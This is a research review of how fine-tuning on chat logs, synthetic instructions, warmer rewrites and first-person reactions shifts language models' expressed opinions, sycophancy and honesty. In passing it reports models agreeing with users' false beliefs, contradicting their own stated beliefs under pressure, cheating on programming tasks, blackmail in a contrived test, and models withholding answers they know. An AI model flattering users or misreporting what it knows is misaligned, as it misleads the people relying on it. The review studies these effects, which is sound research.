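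Human messages can also influence an assistant that never learns to write them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant through practice conversations, with two other language models scoring its performance. The copies differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. One simulated user was a model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model after training on WildChat's human messages.

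In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant that had practised with the WildChat model to the original assistant 58% of the time. The assistant that had practised with the role-player did no better than the original, at 51%. On a separate benchmark, some of the largest gains from practising with the WildChat model were on items about neutrality and cultural sensitivity, which are the closest these studies come to values. Practice with more realistic users, who are ruder and less clear, seems to have made the assistant more considerate.

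Language models both supplied the rewards and judged those items, so the gain might partly reflect preferences those models share. But the rewards were the same for both assistants, so the simulated user caused the difference between them. The experiment compares human messages with machine-written ones, and both simulators are meant to represent people talking privately to a chatbot. A third simulator, trained on public forum posts asking for the same kinds of help, would test whether the privacy of the messages matters.

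## Fine-tuning on chatbot logs

The user simulators learned to write the human side of WildChat, but developers who fine-tune an assistant on chat logs normally train it on the chatbot's replies. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama-2 7B and chats from before mid-July 2023. Their model beat other open models of its size and was particularly good at role-play and coding, but they didn't test its values. In *Value Drifts*, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues tested the values of models fine-tuned on WildChat.

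### Real chats and machine-written instructions

Bhatia and colleagues took four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 255,751 English samples from WildChat and another on 46,801 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks with answers. A language model wrote nearly all of Alpaca from 175 human-written examples, so it contains almost nothing that one person said to another. The researchers trained each copy for three passes through its dataset.

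To get questions that call for judgement, the researchers then took 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, turned statements into questions, removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. Each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, which included avoiding the question. The labels refer to the topic rather than the question's wording, so answering "no" to a question about whether to stop immigration counts as support for immigration.

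Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives three numbers that add up to 1. The labels seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the numbers with two measures. Drift size is the change in the probability of a stance over a stage of training:

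$$M_s = v_s(t') - v_s(t)$$

Here $v_s(t)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at the start of the stage and $v_s(t')$ is the same at the end. Drift time measures how early the change came:

$$\text{drift time} = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

where $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of training steps in the stage, and $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number it took for the stance to come within the margin of error of its eventual peak or low point.

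Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The three changes sum to zero, so the probability of an opposing answer must have fallen by about 0.16. The models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics.

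A drift time of 0.09 over three passes means the change was almost complete about a quarter of the way through the first pass, after roughly 69,000 samples. The Alpaca model's neutrality hardly changed, even though it was trained on about 140,000 samples, counting repeats. A shortage of samples therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although WildChat's samples are longer.

Length could have distorted the result in another way. The researchers cut every answer off at 256 tokens, and WildChat's replies average about twice that. A model that had learned to write replies that long, and to set out the considerations before taking a side, might often have been cut off before it took one. GPT-4o would then have labelled the unfinished answer as neutral.

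### Where the neutrality came from

To find the source of the neutrality, Bhatia and colleagues picked out the training samples that most resembled their questions and had GPT-4o label those too. In WildChat 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat samples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. They trace this to GPT-3.5, which wrote most of WildChat's replies and was known for refusing or staying neutral.

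They link Alpaca's support for immigration to the agreeable tone common in synthetic data. This explanation is less convincing because an agreeable model would support immigration only if the questions leaned that way. Agreeing with somebody who wants to stop immigration would count as opposition.

The explanation for WildChat matters a great deal for the hypothesis about private speech, because a model trained on private conversations can learn a company's policy on contentious questions instead of the users' views. Suppose a man tells GPT-3.5 that he has come to resent the refugees on his street, and asks whether the town should stop taking them. GPT-3.5 replies that it is an AI language model without personal opinions, and lists some considerations on each side. A model trained on that reply learns to produce the disclaimer and the list, not the resentment.

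The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on chat logs can change the opinions a model expresses, but very weak evidence about whether training on private speech can do so. It also doesn't compare private text with public text, because Alpaca's instructions are machine-written and its answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Both datasets contain replies from OpenAI's models, but fine-tuning on them still produced different stances.

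If a model is trained on a chatbot's replies, users' candour could indirectly make it more guarded. People who speak freely probably ask more questions that a cautious chatbot won't answer, so their logs would contain more refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A model that stops taking sides on immigration has changed what it endorses, but it may have learned a single habit that it applies to every contentious subject. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, gives some reason to think so. The researchers ranked 265 values by how strongly a model favours them, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. For many leading models, a value's rank depended heavily on whether favouring it meant refusing the request.

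Further fine-tuning on WildChat made the Olmo model "safer" in this study's terms, meaning that values such as sensitivity to trauma rose relative to values such as luxury and sexual freedom. This would be expected from a dataset with many refusals. The researchers also built a version of the test in which refusing wasn't the expected answer. Changes in values still correlated with the tendency to refuse, though less strongly, so the training they studied probably changed more than refusals.

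One way to separate the effect of the replies from that of the prompts is to keep the prompts and change the model that answers them. Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer prompts from WildChat's users in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They then fine-tuned copies of a Llama base model on 250,000 conversations each, using a different model's replies for each copy. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general chat, the copy trained on replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 41, while the copy trained on replies from Cohere's Command R+ scored 13.

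The same users' messages thus produced assistants of very different quality, depending on which model wrote the replies. Most of the differences on tests of knowledge and reasoning were small, however, and none of the tests measured values. Feuer and Hegde also found that the models' replies were unusually similar, so the choice of model to write them may affect the fine-tuned assistant's opinions less than it affects its AlpacaEval score. Putting the 550 questions to their fine-tuned models would be an easy way to test this.

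### Whether preference optimisation changes it later

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before preference optimisation, which could erase whatever a model learned from the logs. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with three algorithms and two popular datasets of paired replies. The first, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a separate model to score replies, then rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for moving far from its starting point. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses no scoring model and makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO.

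The researchers describe the resulting changes as minimal or absent, but not all of their figures fit that description. With one of the datasets, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had moved the small Llama model on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that the changes are small because the chosen and rejected replies usually take the same stance. The replies differ in length, tone or style, so training on them does little to change the model's opinions. To check this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then ran DPO on the small Llama model that had trained on WildChat. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the model's support for immigration rose by 0.53. When they marked the opposing answers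 as preferred, its opposition rose by 0.46 on immigration and 0.90 on abortion.

PPO hardly moved the same model on immigration, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It seems to have moved the models trained on Alpaca much further. But the paper reports identical drift sizes for the Llama and Qwen versions on all 11 topics, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

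Evidence from other models is mixed. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash given only SFT behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests, including moral dilemmas for an AI and opportunities to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other companies' models.

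*Where do LLM values come from* found that in Olmo, by contrast, the ranking of values changed considerably during both SFT and DPO. SFT made the model safer, and DPO partly reversed this. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

These results can be reconciled if preference optimisation mainly changes the values on which the paired replies differ. Olmo's pairs apparently differed in how readily the replies complied with requests. A developer who fine-tunes on an old chatbot's logs therefore shouldn't count on ordinary preference optimisation to remove that chatbot's stances, unless the paired replies differ on them.

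### When most of the data leans one way

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the share of replies that express an opinion. This shows how the effect depends on that share, which comparing two whole datasets doesn't. They chose multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

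The researchers used half of the selected questions for training and reworded each in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 examples for the two parties. Each example was paired with the majority answer of one group or the other. Across 11 versions of the data, the questions stayed the same while the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. This makes the experiment much cleaner than a comparison between WildChat and Alpaca, but also more artificial, since the models learned to pick a numbered option rather than write a reply.

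Liu and colleagues scored each model by how often it sided with each group. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. The amplification score compares this with $p$, the first group's share of the training data:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

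In an invented example, 70% of the training answers are the Democrats'. The trained model then answers 104 test questions, giving the Democrats' answer to 85, the Republicans' to 15 and some third answer to 4. Agreement excludes the last four, so it is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. Amplification is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15, which means the model leans towards the Democrats more than its data did. Negative amplification would mean that it leaned less than its data, though it could still have a clear preference.

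On questions the training had covered, amplification after SFT averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 for every combination of model and groups. Agreement can't exceed 1, so the highest possible average was 0.25.

Some of this amplification comes from the scoring method. A model that had learned a 70:30 split perfectly would give the Democrats' answer a 70% probability on each question. But Liu and colleagues counted only the model's most likely answer, so it would be counted as choosing the Democrats' answer nearly every time and look far more partisan than its data. When they scored the full set of probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but didn't disappear. Users of a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would see roughly the larger amount of amplification. Amplification also largely disappeared when the researchers trained the models to reason before answering,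 although the majority in the data still shaped the answers.

The models also moved towards the majority group on questions that the training hadn't covered, but less. Most of the movement happened as the group's share went from 30% to 70%, and more lopsided data made little further difference. The models usually ended up less one-sided than their data.

When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data mostly reversed too. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to choose high or low numbers, so their answers on new subjects may not show that they had absorbed a group's outlook. Survey options run in order from one end of a scale to the other, so if a group tends to choose low numbers, a model can match its answer to an unfamiliar question just by choosing a low number. Before this training, the base models picked the first option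 about 95% of the time or more. Replies in a chat log have no numbered options, so a model can't use this shortcut there, and the results for questions the training data didn't cover may not carry over to chat logs.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) examined transfer between less closely related subjects. Fine-tuning on opinionated answers about sports teams changed models' political answers, but not in a clear partisan direction. The researchers suggest that the models, which had previously denied having opinions, may have learned to express them, or that the models may have become less coherent. Learning to express opinions would be the opposite of WildChat's effect. In both cases, the willingness to take a side may transfer to new subjects more easily than the side itself.

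### Which later training undoes a preference

Liu and colleagues compared five training paths that all began with SFT. Some added DPO, some GRPO, and some both. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

To see whether later training could undo a preference, the researchers made 11 starting versions of each model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then varied the mixture of opinions in the final stage of training and looked for one that brought agreement back to 0.5.

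| Training path | Average amplification, covered questions | Average amplification, uncovered questions | Starting versions, out of 11, that no final mixture rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice, in the test of undoing) | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 | At most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 | At most 2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 | 4 to 8, depending on the model |
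| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0 to 7, depending on the model |

A second round of SFT always worked, and the data only had to be roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% from each group. With balanced data, DPO left the models close to where they had started, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing opinions. The path that ended with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated its data least but preserved the old preference most. A method that adds little bias of its own therefore may not remove existing bias.

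The comparison is somewhat biased against the longer paths. Their starting versions had been through two one-sided stages before the final one, so there was more to undo. SFT also used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so it changed the models in much larger steps. With other settings, the gap might well be smaller.

A model's earlier preferences can still affect its behavior after its answers return to balance. Liu and colleagues prompted some Llama models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Models that had been balanced since the first stage complied on 58% of the relevant questions, compared with only 5% to 7% for models that had started with a clear preference and become balanced in the second stage. These figures come from just nine models, but they suggest that the agreement score doesn't fully capture how resistant a model's answers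 are to such prompts.

### What replies on other subjects carry

A developer who wants the benefit of training on chat logs without passing on the old chatbot's politics might remove every conversation about politics. Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach. They took pairs of Llama models that favoured opposite groups and had them answer questions that required no opinions, such as school maths problems and general knowledge questions. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers.

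The smaller models moved slightly towards the group that their teacher favoured. On the covered questions, the paired teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points on average, while their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. But the direction was the same for every training path, pair of groups, kind of task and student model. So replies about fractions can carry a trace of the writer's opinions, although models probably still learn most about a subject from replies that address it.

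Removing individual bad replies from fine-tuning data may not work well either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering often does surprisingly little. It discusses three traits that it calls hereditary: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

Feuer and Hegde had a different model answer the users' prompts, which avoids the old chatbot's habits more thoroughly. But the new replies carry the habits of the model that wrote them, so a developer still has to choose which model's values to pass on.

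### How much chat data to add

Training on fewer chats may do little to limit the effect on a model's values. In the WildChat experiment, the small Llama model became neutral on immigration within about a quarter of the first pass through the log, so using half of the log would probably have produced nearly the same shift.

Mixing the chats with other material may not help much either. Liu and colleagues combined their 2,500 opinion examples with up to 12,500 questions from a general knowledge test. Adding 2,500 questions reduced amplification slightly, but adding more didn't consistently reduce it further. Even when opinions made up only a sixth of the data, the models still exaggerated the imbalance. The experiment didn't test much smaller shares, such as the 1% that chat logs might make up in a developer's fine-tuning data.

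The balance of opinion within each subject seems to matter more than the total number of chats. *Where do LLM values come from* split WildChat into the half that pushed the Olmo model towards safety and the half that pushed against it. Training on the first half alone made the model safer than training on the whole dataset did, because the chats in that half pushed it more consistently in one direction.

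Before adding a log to the training data, a developer should take the subjects that users raise most often and count how often the replies take each stance on them. The developer shouldn't need to read the whole log, since the Olmo researchers got similar and stable predictions of the changes in values from 1% of a dataset, although they call their overall results on prediction somewhat inconclusive.

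A model trained on replies that lean heavily one way is likely to lean at least as far. WildChat's relevant replies were 72.3% neutral, so by this reasoning a model trained on them could become more neutral than the log. The drift sizes that Bhatia and colleagues published don't show whether this happened, because they give the change in each stance, not its final level.

An even split is a reasonable target for abortion or immigration if the developer wants the assistant to stay out of politics. But when users ask for help lying to their families, the developer presumably wants the assistant to decline nearly every time. Amplification is useful in that case, because if 90% of the training replies offer an honest alternative, the model may offer one more often than that.

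If amplification also occurs when a model learns to write people's own words, small differences between private and public opinion could matter. Suppose 55% of public posts support a policy, but only 45% of private messages do. A model trained on the posts could usually favour the policy, while one trained on the messages could usually oppose it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers did change quickly around an even split. But those were survey answers with numbered options, and nobody has shown the same effect with real messages.

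## Do tone and first-person speech carry beliefs and honesty with them?

Fine-tuning a model on replies that favor one side can change its opinions. Private messages also differ from public text in tone, and they are full of reactions that rest on unstated beliefs. A developer could balance every opinion in an archive of messages and still train the model on thousands of people being friendly, tired or annoyed. Some recent experiments changed only the tone of the training replies, or trained models only on everyday reactions, to see what else would change in the models.

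### Making the same replies warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) started with 1,617 ShareGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 chatbot replies to sound like "someone's closest and most supportive friend". Its instructions were to add empathy, reassurance, contractions and the word "we" while keeping every fact and adding little length. The users' messages stayed the same.

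The researchers fine-tuned five assistants on the result, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They then asked the warm models and the originals questions from four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some prompts added a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", a wrong answer that the user believed, or both. GPT-4o marked the answers, accepting a reply if any part of it agreed with the right answer.

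*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint, reports that warm tuning raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average for unmodified questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It also gives a figure of 7.6 points for all prompts without a false belief, including those in which the user expressed a feeling or said that a lot was at stake. A seven-point increase is large, given that the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test.

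The gap of about 3.4 points between 7.6 and 11.0 is a fairer measure of the added sycophancy than the full 11, because the warm models made most of their extra mistakes even when there was no false belief to agree with.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The preprint's breakdown gives these increases in wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User states a false belief | Sad user who states a false belief |
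|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is more than most of these averages. Sadness greatly increased the harm for the two Llama models and Qwen, but on questions without a false belief it slightly reduced the harm for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the strongest of the five and changed least overall, so the effect may be smaller in today's best models.

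### Whether the warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data, but the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, which gave them fewer chances to include the right information, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

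In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on a colder version of the training data, in which GPT-4o had made the rewritten replies direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The warm and cold versions used the same conversations, so the topics can't explain the difference between the warm and cold models. The control is a bit weaker for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

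A cold tone isn't neutral, though. Cold tuning made Llama-70B about 7 points more accurate on plain questions, so directness may have helped enough to hide some damage from the fine-tuning itself. A better control would train on the original replies without rewriting them.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to fine-tune three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on the original ChatGPT replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on replies whose tone depended on the subject.

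The copies trained on the original replies became less accurate too. Averaged over the three models and the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual questions. It may also have happened because the replies came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT that was less accurate than the models trained on them.

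The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained small models on a lot of data, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models with much less data. Nobody trained the larger models on the unrewritten replies, or the small ones on the cold replies. Shi and colleagues also used a different sycophancy test instead of repeating the one in which a user states a false belief about a factual question. On their test, the original models gave a non-sycophantic answer less than 7% of the time, so they had little room to get worse.

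Warmth looked worse in their second experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote new replies to 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests. Warm replies did little harm to factual accuracy this time, but all three models' scores fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. With tone matched to the subject, one model gained 20 points and the others lost 8 and 6. These MASK scores come from only 125 questions. The matched replies also included firm answers to prompts that invited sycophancy, so tone wasn't the only difference.

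### How much tone alone can do

Comparing warm with cold models gives the largest estimate of warmth's effect on accuracy. In the preprint's figures, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B made 8 to 12 more errors per hundred plain questions after warm tuning than after cold tuning, and 10 to 13 more when the user stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues' first experiment compared warm replies with unrewritten ones and found roughly no effect. A model fine-tuned on friendly conversation could plausibly lose several points of accuracy, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to friendliness.

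Even the larger estimate reflects more than register. The rewriting instructions asked GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings, and reassuring someone is an act as well as a way of talking. A model that learns to reassure people whenever possible has learned something close to a value. Because reassurance and correction often conflict, this could explain why a model told to keep the facts in its training replies gave fewer facts in its answers. A test of register alone would change the contractions, slang and sentence length but keep the amount of reassurance the same.

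The warm replies were informal and soothing, while the cold ones were formal and direct. Candid private speech is often informal and direct, as in "ugh, yeah, you have to tell her", and neither study trained a model on anything like that. If reassurance causes the errors, training on blunt messages shouldn't produce them. But private messages also contain plenty of insincere praise, which is much closer to the warm replies.

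Instructions can change tone without any training, but their effects are less consistent. Telling Qwen-32B to be warm raised its errors by 4 points on plain questions and 9 points on questions that included a false belief. The same instruction made Llama-70B 4 points more accurate on plain questions. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with the opposite instruction, to put accuracy first. This reduced sycophancy in every model, but also made them withhold deserved validation more often. About half of these new failures were severe. So current models still seem to connect kindness with agreement, at least when they follow a short instruction.

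### Falsehoods that people repeat

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a superstition, a myth or another popular misconception. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, because a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting the mistakes in it.

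Later assistants largely reversed this. Before fine-tuning, the three small models in Shi and colleagues' study chose the true answer 73% to 82% of the time. Each question offered two options, so guessing would score 50% and the figures aren't comparable with those from 2021. The questions have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The improvement is fragile, since fine-tuning on ordinary ChatGPT replies lowered the same models' scores by 3 to 9 points.

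TruthfulQA is evidence that models learn people's sincere mistakes, and private messages would probably add more of these, whatever their tone.

### Training on first-person reactions

In candid speech, people often react to things but rarely state principles. In the recordings that Atari and colleagues studied, people mostly followed or broke moral rules without naming them. If a model learned only from explicit statements, it would learn very little about values from such talk.

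*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up a belief that its training data hardly mentions. The study used a theory by Aaron Beck, whose work underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. The researchers chose three pairs of these beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

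The training data covered 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, each followed by a question like "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote a short reply to each from the perspective of someone holding each of the six beliefs. In an invented example, someone who feels incapable thinks, "Of course I got the timetable wrong," and someone who feels capable thinks, "I'll find another way there." Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. Each model was trained on about 343 replies reflecting a single belief, with an instruction to speak as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

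To see whether the belief had spread, the researchers wrote a questionnaire of 96 other situations, each with six possible replies. Nine clinicians, who weren't told which belief each reply expressed, identified the intended one 79.5% of the time. The main analysis used 60 items about things the training questions never asked for. These were general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what one notices or remembers, and why things happen. The models didn't write answers. For each possible reply, the researchers calculated

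$$S = \frac{\log P(r \mid c)}{n}$$

where $P(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives the whole reply $r$ after the situation and question $c$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply. This is the average log probability that the model gives each token, so long replies aren't at a disadvantage. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected with six options. After training, they chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of items. The increase was 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

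The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices on its side. If training had only made the models more negative overall, they would have moved towards all three negative beliefs equally, and each would have made up 33%. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved the models more towards "worthless". The clinicians often confused those two beliefs as well. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't produce the pattern.

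The researchers also split the training sentences by how easily a reader could guess the belief behind them. Training on the half that was harder to guess from produced a shift about 4 points smaller, but the belief still spread to the untrained items in proportion. This is the most relevant result for private messages because it suggests that a model can pick up an outlook from remarks that barely hint at it.

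"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the model learned. Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply got after the prompt "Say something", to remove any general preference for certain sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6, and the shift was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had apparently become more inclined to talk like an incapable person in any situation, which is a cruder change than learning to interpret events through a belief.

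### Effects on honesty and on the assistant

The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. The researchers added the option "I don't know" to the TruthfulQA questions and looked at those that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model got right without it. The incapable version gave the new option a probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the capable version. Both versions could answer about the same number of questions correctly, but training on late buses and similar mishaps had made the incapable version less likely to give those answers.

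The effect on giving way under pressure was less consistent. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the incapable version was 11 to 47 points more likely than the capable one to change its answer when a user pushed back. The two versions did not differ in a Qwen model or a Gemma model. None of the beliefs consistently made models go along with a wrong answer the user had stated, and none made them more willing to help with harmful requests.

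The shifts persisted when the model spoke as an assistant, but they were smaller. Wu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire without any instruction and again with the standard "You are a helpful assistant." Between 44% and 88% of the shift remained, depending on the model and the setting. A 20-point shift would shrink to about 9 to 18 points.

They also presented the same sentences in different ways, which is relevant to how a developer might use private messages. The table shows the shift towards the trained belief in percentage points.

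| How the training data presented the reactions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The effect was strongest when the model produced the reactions as its own replies, but about three-quarters or more of it remained when the reactions were attributed to somebody else. This is some evidence that a model can't learn from an archive of other people's messages without taking on something from them. But models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, so they distinguished to some extent between Sam's thoughts and their own.

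Unlike this data, a real archive has writers who don't share one belief. When the researchers replaced part of the training data with replies written from a different belief, the model's preference for the target belief weakened more than when they used neutral replies. In an archive of messages from thousands of airline staff, the influence of confident and discouraged writers would partly cancel out. The effect would be more likely to persist where most writers share an outlook, perhaps contempt for customers or fear of a particular manager.

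The six beliefs are also about the speaker's own worth and ability. The study included no model trained on the reactions of someone who thinks customers deserve to be lied to, so it is plausible but untested that moral beliefs would spread in a similar way.

### Whether a character's beliefs replace the model's knowledge

A model could also learn to speak for a character while keeping its own beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined this with historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in each character's voice. To measure what the model represented as true, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones.

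After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When the researchers presented such claims as the model's own and then challenged them, the model defended them only 14% of the time.

A more thorough method of training in a character's voice had a larger effect. It used preference optimisation to favour replies that fitted a written description of the character's outlook, then trained the model on the character's reflections about itself. The false beliefs rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 before, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also be measuring how plausible a statement sounds in a given setting.

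These results fit Wu and colleagues' finding about "I don't know", where the training hardly changed the models' knowledge but did change whether their answers showed it. A factual quiz could therefore miss the damage in a model trained on private messages, unless it includes an easy way to avoid answering or a user who disagrees.

### Writing pretraining data as first-person dialogue

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately using first-person speech from the start of training. They argue that today's models learn their skills from a jumble of authors and get their values only afterwards, and that these values are shallow and easy to remove. They would instead rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". A novel would come with an introduction such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and a lesson on forestry might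 come from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land.

Much of the text would become scripted dialogue, in which the "I" talks with teachers, friends and relatives. Simple material would come first, so a definition of honesty would precede dilemmas in journalism or law. Existing language models would do the rewriting, because there would be too much text to rewrite by hand. Aydin and colleagues expect skills and values learned together to be harder to separate later. They ran no experiments and present the idea as something to think about.

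The proposed dialogues would look like private conversation but wouldn't be candid. In one sample, the grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you," and the first-person speaker agrees. A real grandfather might say that and then complain about the neighbours. The scripts would put the moral content of public text into the form of a family chat, so even if training on them worked very well, we would learn little about training on real messages.

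Wu and colleagues' results give the proposal mixed support. Models learned most from reactions they produced as their own side of a conversation, which favours scripted dialogue. But the first-person thought record had less effect than the reports about Sam, so writing "I" isn't enough by itself, and an introduction to *Moby Dick* may add very little. Those were small fine-tuning runs, and pretraining could work differently. Tice and colleagues got a large effect in pretraining from articles, lectures and stories about AIs behaving well, without rewriting the rest of the corpus as part of someone's life. Aydin and colleagues' rewrite is much more expensive, so it would need a larger effect to be worth doing.

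## Which training stage and which data produce sycophancy

Training a model on replies rewritten to be warmer can make it agree with false beliefs more often, but most assistants flatter people without such training. A developer who wants to add private conversations needs to know what causes sycophancy. If it comes from training on users' approval, the developer can use the chats and leave out the ratings. If it comes from imitating chatbots' replies, chat logs are a risk with or without ratings. If base models already learn it from the public web, private text may add little to it.

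Most researchers have attributed sycophancy to training on human approval. If the people who choose between replies in preference optimisation tend to pick the one that agrees with the user, training makes agreement more likely. A 2023 study led by Mrinank Sharma found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply, and that models trained to predict their choices often scored such a reply higher. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew seemed to fit the same explanation.

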